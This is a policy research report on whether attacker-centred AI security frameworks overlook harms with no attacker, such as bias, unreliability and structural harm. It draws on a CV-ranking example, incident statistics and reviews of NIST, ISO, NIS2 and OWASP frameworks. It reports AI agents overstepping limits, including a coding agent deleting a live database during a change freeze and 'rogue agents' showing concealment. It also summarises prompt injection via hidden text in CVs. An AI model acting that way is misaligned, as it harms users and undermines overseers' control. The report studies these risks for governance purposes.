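# Whether attacker-centred risk framing leaves AI accidents, misalignment and societal harms without an owner

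## What does an attacker-centred view of AI risk look for, and what does it pass over?

AI security protects AI systems, and the data and computers behind them, from people who try to steal from them, tamper with them or disable them. It grew out of computer security and, like that field, starts with the attacker. Before deciding what to defend, an engineer writes a threat model, which *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes as an account of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objectives. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers both attack and defence, and applies to anything from a single piece of data to a whole environment. Attacker-centred framing means identifying and ranking risks in this way, by asking which adversary could cause them and how.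 Critics object that AI systems also cause harm without an adversary, and that a list of adversaries makes nobody responsible for finding that harm.

Security engineers traditionally defend three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read a system's information, integrity means that only people with permission can alter its data or behaviour, and availability means that the system works when its legitimate users need it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, apply these properties to AI, where an attacker who extracts training data from a model breaches its confidentiality and one who poisons that data breaches its integrity. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, break every security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to get at it, and a vulnerability,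 which is a weakness the adversary can exploit, so a problem without an adversary is not a security problem under their definition.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a large employer buys a tool for ranking job applicants. A language model scores each CV against the job description from 0 to 100, and the recruiters read only the top twenty.

A threat model for this tool is easy to write. A thief might steal the applicants' records, breaching confidentiality. A saboteur might poison the past hiring decisions on which the vendor trains the model, a recruiter might manipulate the tool into shortlisting a friend, and an applicant might doctor a CV, all of which would compromise integrity. Somebody might flood the system on the closing date, disrupting availability. Some of these attacks already happen. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection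 Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs and found that about 1% contained hidden text, which software reads but people do not see.

The threat model also leads to fixes. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested such manipulation on four language models. Instructions planted in CVs succeeded up to about 96% of the time, and requests from insiders without the right permissions up to about 65%. When the researchers clearly marked the source of each text and who could authorise what, the rates fell to below 6% and to 1%, respectively.

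Roy and colleagues also tested the models without an attacker, using honest CVs and no tampering with the training data. They removed known qualifications from, or added them to, 210 CVs. For a software engineering post, one model's average score correctly dropped from 72.0 to 59.5 when they cut three required qualifications, but the same model still recommended the weakened CV for the shortlist every time. When the task was to check qualifications one by one, the models detected missing requirements between 26% and 87% of the time, depending on the model. All four models also picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate was listed second, and two of them picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate was listed first.

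The tool may also rank one group lower. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. The later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with identical work histories. The male versions drew higher average salary estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role. Part of that gap came from names and pronouns, and part from adjectives the researchers had added ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women). Roy and colleagues varied Indian surnames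 by caste and found no overall effect.

The gaps are small, and studies differ on who is disadvantaged. This gives employers a reason to measure the gaps, since they can disappear or reverse with the next version of the model, and nothing in the threat model would prompt anyone to check.

### Two filters

Two separate tests keep these failures off the list: whether somebody attacked the system, and whether the damage fell on the system and its owner or on people outside. A glossary that ASPR, the US government's health preparedness agency, takes from NIST combines both tests by defining an attack as malicious activity aimed at the resources of an information system.

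Writers tend to distinguish safety from security by either the cause of harm or its victim. Lin and colleagues go by cause, defining safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attack. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, goes by victim, defining safety as stopping a system from harming its surroundings and security as stopping the surroundings from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for the two ideas, also goes by victim. Qi and colleagues use both. The vocabulary was unsettled long before language models. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that the terms had inconsistent meanings across power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications.

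A case can pass one filter and fail the other. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee whose AI agent tried to delete all her messages, which is damage to the system's own user with no attacker. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam letters is malicious but does not harm the chatbot.

An attacker-centred view can treat the same harm differently depending on its cause. If a saboteur poisons a hiring tool's training data so that it marks down older applicants, the employer has an integrity breach and a security team to deal with it. If the tool learns the same habit from the employer's own past decisions, the rejected applicants are just as badly off, but the threat model does not cover the harm to them. Zhang and colleagues' threat model, which is sensible for its purpose, contains one human attacker, the "malicious job applicant", so applicants appear in it only as potential attackers, even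 though a bad ranking would hurt them.

Whoever writes a threat model chooses whom it protects. Rescorla counts malicious model providers among the possible attackers, which puts the user on the protected side. Someone could equally write a threat model to protect job applicants, but it would still need an attacker. Roy and colleagues point out that an instruction to waive a requirement is an attack when an ordinary recruiter gives it and a valid exception when an authorised administrator does. By the same logic, an administrator who uses real authority to shut out good candidates is not an attacker.

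Four kinds of failure are in dispute between the critics and their opponents. In the hiring example they look like this, with one ordinary attack for comparison:

| Failure | In the job-ranking tool | Is there an attacker? | Who bears the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated CV | Hidden text lifts a weak candidate | Yes | The employer, and applicants pushed down the list |
| Discrimination | Equal CVs from one group score lower | No | Applicants |
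| Unreliability | The score depends on order, or misses a gap in skills | No | Applicants and the employer |
| Misaligned objectives | The tool learns to please recruiters instead of finding good candidates | Disputed | Applicants and the employer |
| Structural harm | Many employers use one tool, and the same people fail everywhere | No | Applicants, and the labour market as a whole |

Discrimination fails both filters. Unreliability passes one, because the employer pays for bad hires and so has a reason to look for the problem, which it lacks when only applicants are harmed. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety issue, along with bugs and specification errors, although a model that works against its developers can also look like an adversary. Structural harm is the hardest of the four to fit, since every tool involved may be working properly.

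Khlaaf also worries about the phrase "works as intended". In safety engineering, the analyst assumes that the system meets its specification and asks whom it hurts in doing so. Khlaaf argues that AI developers have often treated meeting the intent as if that were the safety measure. A hiring system built to find "people like our best current staff" may do so and still harm applicants who are unlike them.

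### The worst case and the average

The two fields also reason differently about likelihood, and Lin and colleagues explain why with the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes the number, and if it doesn't match, he knows that something went wrong. This works very well against noise, because random damage hardly ever produces a text that fits the original checksum. It is useless against Eve, who wants to change the message, because she can compute a fresh checksum for her altered text and send both. This is true even if her text is identical to one that noise could have produced. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve does not have.

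Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that an accident may set off one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the trigger sets off every time. If the hiring tool reads two million CVs a year, such a fault spoils about two rankings by chance, which an employer might reasonably accept. Once an applicant learns the trigger and posts it online, that estimate no longer holds. Bishop (2015), in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a contribution to a safety engineers' mailing list, adds that the number of possible attacks keeps growing while the set of possible accidents stays fairly fixed.

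In machine learning, engineers optimise for different things when they work on accidents and on attacks. Let L(θ, x) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with settings θ does on input x. To reduce accidents, engineers choose θ to minimise the average of L over the inputs the model is likely to meet, whereas to resist attacks they minimise the maximum of L over all the inputs an adversary could choose. Qi and colleagues note that security researchers therefore judge a defence almost in binary terms, and one successful bypass largely discredits it. By that standard, they would discard measures that do reduce accidents.

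Looking for the worst case can miss discrimination, because a bias of two percentage points is a rate and has no worst case. Gao and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of profiles. In 953 pairs only the White-named candidate advanced, and in 443 only the Black-named one did. The difference of 510 pairs is the 2.12-point bias. No single pair among these 1,396 proves anything, since hundreds went the other way. Finding the bias requires counting outcomes across many pairs, and a tester looking for one spectacular failure would have nothing to report.

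Counting also has limits. Qi and colleagues think that, with enough data, probabilities describe accidental failures fairly well. Khlaaf is more doubtful, arguing that nobody can yet quantify the new failures of machine learning models the way engineers quantify those of industrial control systems. Hiring is easy to test because a researcher can swap a name and run the test again 24,000 times, but nobody can design such a test for a failure they haven't thought of.

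### Users who are not quite attackers

Plenty of real behaviour falls between accident and attack. Qi and colleagues cite Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot, as a case where casual users feed a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for fun and get harmful behaviour back. Rescorla describes users who ask for something forbidden without knowing where the limits are, and users who are refused a harmless request and try again with a sob story about losing their job. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) count as manipulation any subtle self-promotion that adds no new qualification but aims to sway the model. They find that it reliably raises a candidate's rank when the candidates are similar and few others do it. Applicants have long padded their CVs. Whether doing so now makes them adversaries depends on who writes the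 threat model, and a filter based on intent is hard to apply when the motive is so ordinary.

### The critique, and two replies

Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that threat modelling is "not suited for measuring hazards and potential harms" that AI systems cause, because its purpose is to protect a system from the outside world. Organisations give staff and budgets to the risks they list, so if they list only threats from adversaries, nobody is responsible for harms that no adversary causes.

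A risk framework built for accidents can overlook attackers, so the security frame is not the only one that can leave a risk unattended. Qi and colleagues recount that US regulators already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks, but in 2014 still had to issue guidance to get them to consider cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also searched a 2023 technical report on a language model and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security".

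One reply is that security can widen to cover harms that involve no attacker. Rescorla traces malicious and innocent misbehaviour to the same source, the unpredictability of the models, and reports that current best practice for AI agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage. A limit on what an agent can delete works whether an attacker or an accident triggers the deletion. Security also has working institutions, such as channels for reporting flaws, payments to outsiders who find them, teams that try to break systems, and standards, and extending these may be quicker than building new ones. The argument is good for agents that delete files but weaker for the hiring tool, where the ranking is itself the damage and there is no further action to contain. Khlaaf would instead place security within safety, treating threats as one type of hazard in a broader safety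 assessment, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) adopts that arrangement.

The other reply is that these harms already have owners outside the security department. Gao and colleagues give several examples from hiring: the EU's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk, New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination. On this view, a security team can leave bias to employment lawyers without neglecting its job. Lin and colleagues want to keep the two fields distinct, and expect this to sharpen research and help funders decide where to put their money.

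Both replies depend on what it takes to own a harm. An owner is a person or body with the duty to look for a kind of harm, the power to fix it, and someone to answer to if they fail. For hidden text in CVs, the vendor's security team can meet all three conditions. For a tool that scores women lower, the conditions may be split between the employer, who answers to the courts but cannot retrain the model, and the developer, who can retrain it but never sees who got the job. A right to sue lets a rejected applicant hold someone to account, but it does not by itself make anyone look for the harm beforehand. And if ten employers use the same tool and all ten reject the same applicant, each may pass its own audit, and none can change what the other nine do.

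## How much recorded AI harm has no attacker?

About half of the publicly recorded incidents of AI harm were unintentional. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. In July 2026, its breakdown by intent covered 988 incidents, of which 560 were unintentional (57%), 416 intentional (42%) and 12 unclear (1%).

The breakdown uses an MIT taxonomy that also sorts incidents into seven domains. The database gives counts for the five largest, which leaves 40 incidents for the other two combined.

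| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm | 40 | 4% |

Two narrower categories, lack of capability or robustness (253 incidents) and unfair discrimination or misrepresentation (115), are similar to the failures in the hiring example. Together they make up 37% of the total, and a threat model would not cover most of them.

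Published lists of AI risks split more evenly between intentional and unintentional causes. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and coded 1,480 of them by cause. About 35% were intentional, about 35% were unintentional, and the rest left intent unclear. These figures measure the concerns of people who write about AI, and a risk can appear in many frameworks without having hurt anyone.

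### The deliberate share is growing

The incident data supported the critics more a few years ago than it does now. The MIT AI Risk Repository runs an AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database. In its data, the share of incidents classified as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share over those years, while the share involving a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

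The tracker held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, more than the 988 above, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Across the full dataset, the MIT AI Risk Repository classifies about half of the incidents as intentional, and malicious use is the largest domain.

A newer and much larger count has a higher share of deliberate harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They classed 43% as malicious use and 13% as system failures, compared with 29% and 26% in the smaller count. The sources may explain some of the difference, since about two-thirds of the incidents come only from a monitor that groups news reports, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

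On these figures, deliberate harm is not a minor part of the problem. But the number of system failures could be rising even though their share is shrinking. If failures double while scams quadruple, for example, failures' share falls.

### Few attackers attack the AI system

Most of the wrongdoers in these records use AI against other people. Of the 283 malicious-use incidents in the AI Incident Database, 193 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, 84 involve disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns, and six involve cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Attacks on AI systems themselves fall under the privacy and security domain, which also includes unintended leaks. That domain contains 76 of the 988 incidents, so by this coding attacks on AI systems make up at most 8% of the total.

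Allmendinger and colleagues make the same distinction in their coding instructions. In April 2026 hackers got Meta's support chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses the hackers supplied, then took over the accounts. The researchers class this as an attack on an AI system. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly survey of new entries in the AI Incident Database, lists a different kind of case, in which scammers used an AI-generated picture of a Florida couple's missing puppy to request a fraudulent vet payment. The scammers did not need to break into anything, so the image generator's security team would have had no breach to find.

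An intentional incident may not involve an outside wrongdoer, because the intent may be the developer's own. In MIT's taxonomy, an outcome is intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal, such as when somebody deliberately programs an AI to deceive or show bias. In the database, humans are the main cause of only 281 incidents, and neither humans nor AI are the main cause of another 8. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must therefore have an AI system as their main cause.

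*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's policy site, contrasts two failures of facial recognition. People who alter their features to get past a home security camera cause a security incident. A system that keeps failing to recognise people with certain features as human also harms them, but there is no attacker. To prevent a repeat of the first, investigators need to know how easy the trick is and how many people know it, and general incident reports do not include those details. The article also recommends a clear route from safety staff to security staff, because an accident may expose a weakness that someone could later exploit.

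AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can cause similar damage with or without an attacker. Among the 109 entries added between February and April 2026, Atherton counted seven in which agents or other software tools went wrong during ordinary work and five that involved hacking, malicious automation or other adversarial use. In one case, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a task in the company's test environment. In another, malicious add-ons for an agent called OpenClaw reportedly stole users' credentials. The limits on agents that Rescorla describes would help in both cases.

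Many misuse incidents also lack an identifiable owner. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer of the AI system for 1,706 of their 3,828 malicious-use incidents. They could match 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. In that group, the share of malicious use fell from 43% to 8%, and the share of system failures rose from 13% to 30%. The group excludes private companies such as OpenAI, so it does not represent the whole industry. Still, failures without an attacker make up a much larger share of the incidents involving listed companies' systems than the overall count suggests.

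### How reliable is the sorting?

Automatic classification produced the 988-incident breakdown, and MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of such models. Two expert reviewers classified ten incidents separately, then resolved their disagreements and agreed on an answer for each. On questions of cause, all eight models matched the agreed answers more often than the two reviewers had initially matched each other.

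That result is encouraging but weak. The causal score combines ratings of who caused the harm, whether they meant to, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The timing rating is usually easy, since 958 of the 988 incidents happened after deployment. Ten incidents are also too few to settle whether intentional or unintentional incidents are the majority. The majority would flip if the software had wrongly classified 73 intentional incidents as unintentional, an error rate of about 7%. The MIT team plans to run a larger test and then reclassify the full database.

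Allmendinger and colleagues ran a larger check on their coding, comparing their main model with a human coder on 100 incidents. Agreement across all the labels was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The coding behind their finding that malicious use is the larger category is therefore better supported, but careful coding cannot correct for incidents that never reached the databases.

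### What gets into the record

Reporting to these databases is voluntary, and companies rarely do it. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to listed companies, which reported only 33 of them in their own securities filings. The databases depend instead on what journalists cover and what editors look for.

By the end of July 2026, entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,618, so the 988 entries in the breakdown are only about three-fifths of the total. Atherton groups the latest 148 by theme. Of these, 64 (43%) involve scams, influence operations or synthetic sexual abuse, where somebody usually meant to deceive or harm. But 14 of the 25 entries on influence operations concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated election material there and worked backwards through the local press. Without those 14, the share would be 37%. Atherton warns readers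 not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Counting rules also affect the result. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions differ on whether to include near misses, and asks whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Atherton's list has two entries for two scams aimed at the owners of two missing dogs in Florida. It has one entry for an error by Discord's automated moderation that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users, and one for the reported failure of Google's earthquake alerts to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Counting this way can hide the scale of a faulty system that repeats its mistake thousands of times. It can also hide the scale of organised crime, since a scam network that used 15,500 web domains is a single entry.

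Even a consistent count would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that incident numbers depend on how many people are exposed to a risk, how often exposure leads to harm, and how readily people report that harm. For example, they consider Americans who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask how often the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage such thoughts or behaviour.

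Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to twelve for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues made their own estimate, mostly by extending figures from OpenAI to other companies' chatbots. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024, with a bad response in 2.4 million, and 12 million in 2025, with a bad response in 4 million. On these rough figures, the number of bad responses grew by only two-thirds, while the risk in any one conversation fell from 60% to 33%. The database held 14 entries for the two years, compared with an estimated total of more than six million bad responses, none of which needed an attacker.

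The same caution applies to the rising share of incidents that MIT's tracker classes as intentional. Deepfake scams may have become more common, or journalists may have become more interested in them, and the tracker cannot separate the two. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation, says its reports cannot show how often problems happen or establish a stable trend.

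Slow, widely spread harms are especially likely to go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues find that databases built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The two smallest domains in the AI Incident Database cover over-reliance on AI, worsening job quality, concentration of power and environmental damage, and together they contain 40 incidents. A hiring tool that scores one group slightly lower may never produce an event for a journalist to report, because no single rejection reveals the gap.

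Some attacks are also missing from the record. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they note that attackers do not announce themselves and that failed attacks go unreported. The counts of attacks and of harms without an attacker are therefore both too low, by unknown amounts. For harms too common, diffuse or private to show up as separate incidents, the researchers recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

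## Do security frameworks really leave out failures without an attacker?

General information security has long counted accidents. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which dates from 2012, gives US federal agencies a method for assessing the risks to their computer systems. NIST divides the possible causes of trouble, or threat sources, into four types, and only one of them is an attacker:

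- Adversarial sources are people, organisations or states that try to exploit an agency's dependence on computers.
- Accidental sources are "erroneous actions taken by individuals" in their everyday work, such as an administrator deleting the wrong folder.
- Structural sources are failures of equipment, software or cooling through ageing, exhausted resources or other conditions that "exceed expected operating parameters". (This has nothing to do with structural harm.)
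- Environmental sources are disasters and failures of outside infrastructure, such as floods and power cuts.

NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could be caused by hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. NIST therefore uses "vulnerability" for a weakness that any of these sources could exploit, even by accident. Under its guide, assessors judge how likely an attack is by rating the adversary's intent, capability and targeting, and use historical evidence and other data for everything else.

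ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard on managing information security risk, similarly labels each threat in its catalogue of typical threats as deliberate, accidental or environmental. Some threats have more than one label. Fire has all three because an arsonist, a careless smoker or lightning can start a fire.

EU law requires many organisations to cover accidents in their security measures. The NIS2 directive applies to sectors such as energy, transport and health, and Article 21 requires security measures based on an "all-hazards approach". The directive's preamble mentions fire, flood and power failures alongside theft. The security field's general rules therefore include failures without an attacker.

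### Something has to break

NIST's assessors also consider damage to individuals, other organisations and the whole country, so they count a wider range of victims than a typical threat model does. But NIST limits information security risks by how the harm comes about, defining them as those that "arise from the loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of information or systems.

Suppose an administrator accidentally emails job applicants' files to a stranger. The guide covers this mishap and the harm to the applicants, even though nobody attacked anything, because the files are no longer confidential. Now suppose a hiring tool scores women lower. The files are still private, nobody has tampered with them, and the tool is still available. The four threat sources don't fit well either. The software has not exceeded its expected operating parameters, because this is how it normally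 behaves.

An agency could try to make bias fit by arguing that an unfair score is false information and therefore a loss of integrity. But security engineers use that term for improper changes, and nobody changed the score. The agency could also add a category, since NIST offers the four types as a starting point for organisations to adapt. But NIST's rating scale for non-adversarial sources measures how much of an organisation's computing an error or accident affects, so a tool that discriminates while running smoothly would rate close to zero. The harm to applicants would count only at a later step, after somebody had put the bias on the list.

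The other two texts have similar limits. ISO/IEC 27005 describes information security risk in terms of harm to an organisation. Under NIS2, an incident has to compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Damage to other people then helps determine whether the organisation must report the incident.

### Catalogues of attacks on AI

Two of the best-known AI security references contain only attacks. The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity, extracting private information and, for generative models, getting around restrictions on misuse. The taxonomy has no category for a model that invents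 facts without anyone provoking it. It does mention fairness, but as something engineers may sacrifice when they harden a model against attack.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists attackers' tactics (their aims at each stage) and techniques (how they achieve those aims). The techniques come from real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. One technique, "external harms", includes harm to users and society, so ATLAS covers victims outside the organisation, but it does not cover accidents. The security company Trend Micro noted in 2024 that accidental risk often comes from a weakness that is neither an ATLAS technique nor a vulnerability listed by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project.

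### The OWASP lists

That description fits OWASP's current lists less well. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks for software developers, and in August 2026 it published a new top ten for applications built on large language models (LLMs). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the ranking was weighted three-quarters on a vote of practitioners and one-quarter on incident data. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms.

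This method does not require an entry to involve an attacker, and several of the listed risks can occur without one. Excessive agency, in third place, means that an AI system can do more than its job requires. For example, a developer who wants a model to read documents may install an add-on that can also delete them. In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applied the term "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause might be a hostile instruction hidden in an email, or a harmless but badly written request. The remedies are to remove unnecessary tools, narrow the permissions and have a person approve important actions.

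Sensitive information disclosure, ranked second, can also be accidental. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that users may mistakenly enter personal data or passwords that the model later reveals to someone else. Even prompt injection, ranked first, covers input from legitimate users that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

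The clearest case is misinformation, in seventh place. The 2025 entry, OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, describes a company that offers a medical chatbot without making sure it is accurate. The chatbot gives bad advice, patients are harmed, and they successfully sue. OWASP notes that the breakdown "did not require a malicious attacker", but files the case under "Example Attack Scenarios". It mentions the harm to patients but presents the risk mainly as one to the company, which faces "reputational and financial damage", and treats the lawsuit as the reason to act.

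Misinformation and excessive agency are closely related. Rescorla explains that a model uses tools by writing text that the surrounding software turns into actions. A harmful action is therefore a wrong answer sent to a tool instead of a person. Invicti imagines a coding assistant that files an urgent report about a security hole it made up, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. With permission to change live systems, the same assistant could do more damage.

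Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap between the two. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, though it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP argues that this is because teams defend against prompt injection so well that few successful attacks reach the public databases.

The gap over misinformation gives the critics some support. Security practitioners underrated a failure that needs no attacker, and because their vote carried most of the weight, misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh. But the support is limited because misinformation can also help attackers. In another of OWASP's scenarios, attackers find out which non-existent software packages coding assistants tend to recommend, then publish malicious packages under those names.

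Discrimination does not have its own entry, but biased training data is one possible cause of misinformation, and Infosecurity Magazine lists bias among the possible effects of prompt injection. An attacker can also poison training data to introduce biases, which OWASP covers under data and model poisoning. The list therefore covers a hiring tool that a saboteur has biased, but it covers one that learned its bias from past decisions only if somebody treats the tool's scores as misinformation. Checking a model's output against reliable sources, the usual remedy for misinformation, would not reveal the bias, because no source gives an applicant's correct score.

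### Agents that go wrong by themselves

OWASP published a separate list for AI agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in December 2025, after review by a board that included researchers from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say they designed its entries in response to real incidents. Most of the ten involve an attack, such as hidden instructions, stolen credentials or forged messages between agents, but the last three can begin without one.

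Cascading failures are errors that spread from one agent to connected agents. The security company Tenable (2025) notes that a single error or false signal can start one. In human-agent trust exploitation, an agent's confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the last entry, rogue agents, as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes in 2025. Other descriptions are narrower. Snyk's training course *Rogue agents* defines them as "malicious or compromised", and Tenable defines them as compromised agents that show misalignment. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls them "compromised or misaligned", while PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* focuses on how an agent behaves after it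 starts to diverge, whatever the cause.

The wording affects what a security team does next. A team that takes "compromised" literally will look for an intruder, and in the Replit case there was none. PointGuard AI's wording is more useful here because the team can act on the agent's behaviour before it knows the cause.

### Who and what the frameworks cover

The table compares the frameworks on the four disputed kinds of failure. "Only if something breaks" means that the framework covers a failure only if it compromises data or a service.

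| Framework | Discrimination | Unreliability | Misaligned objectives | Structural harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST risk assessment guide | No | Only if something breaks | Only if something breaks | No |
| ISO/IEC 27005 | No | Only if something breaks | Only if something breaks | No |
| NIS2 | No | Only if something breaks | Only if something breaks | Partly: shared suppliers |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Only through an attack | Only through an attack | Only through an attack | No |
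| MITRE ATLAS | Only through an attack | Only through an attack | Only through an attack | No |
| OWASP list for LLM applications | Only as a cause or effect of other entries | Yes | Partly: limits on the damage | No |
| OWASP list for agents | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: errors that spread between agents |

NIS2 gets a "partly" for structural harm because it lets national authorities and EU bodies jointly assess critical supply chains that many organisations depend on. The other general frameworks leave each organisation to assess its own risks. NIST recommends adding up several moderate risks, which together may be serious, but the organisation adds up only the risks it can see.

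Security frameworks cover accidents that hurt a system's operator and some that hurt outsiders, but they largely leave out discrimination against outsiders. The general frameworks cover outsiders when their data leaks or a service they rely on fails, and OWASP covers them when a chatbot misinforms them. None of these frameworks covers an unfair system that leaks nothing, stays online and makes no checkable false statement.

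NIST's 2012 guide recognises four kinds of threat source for computer systems in general, while its AI taxonomy, AI 100-2, recognises only attackers. This makes AI security look narrower than computer security as a whole, but the comparison is a little unfair because the guide is a method for assessing an organisation's risks and AI 100-2 is a reference work on attacks. NIST covers bias elsewhere, including in a 2024 profile of the risks of generative AI. ATLAS is also no narrower than the catalogue it is modelled on, MITRE's ATT&CK, which lists attacks on ordinary computer systems and leaves out accidents too.

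The OWASP lists cover unreliability more broadly than the general frameworks do, because they include false answers even when every system is working and no data has leaked. AI security as a whole has therefore not become narrower. The danger is that an organisation will use a catalogue of attacks as a complete list of AI risks, although its compilers never meant it to cover accidents.

### What a place on the list does

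A listed failure has a name, a definition and a set of recommended fixes, so somebody is more likely to look for it. People downloaded the 2026 list for LLM applications more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP (2026). Companies sell products and training based on individual entries, and Snyk has a course on rogue agents. The 2026 edition also has an appendix that matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's generative AI profile, which helps compliance staff fit the risks into existing programmes. Discrimination is not one of the ten risks the appendix starts from, so it misses out on much of this help.

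Listing a failure does not give it an owner. OWASP cannot order a company to follow its lists or penalise one that doesn't. Readers also have the power to fix only some of the listed problems. An application's developer can remove an agent's permission to delete files, but usually cannot retrain a model that another company built. Accountability comes from outside OWASP. In OWASP's own example of misinformation, Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot's false advice because a passenger sued.

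NIST's guide has more force for US federal agencies, which have legal duties to manage information security, but NIST only encourages private companies to use it. NIS2 comes closest to creating an owner. It requires an organisation's management to approve and oversee its security measures, allows managers to be held liable if they fail to do so, and lets regulators fine the most important organisations up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directors of an energy company may therefore be held responsible if an AI system cuts off customers' electricity by mistake, but NIS2 doesn't make them responsible for a hiring tool that ranks applicants unfairly.

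## What happened to bias when Britain and the United States turned from AI "safety" to AI "security"?

Britain is a public example of the gap critics describe. In November 2023 the government launched the AI Safety Institute, a research body that tests the most advanced AI models, and included bias among the risks it would study. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias. Ministers named other programmes that would deal with bias. One of those programmes ended within weeks, and in July 2026 the government abolished the department that ran them.

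### The original plan

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute, gave more detail. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early testing:

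- Dual-use capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or acquire a weapon.
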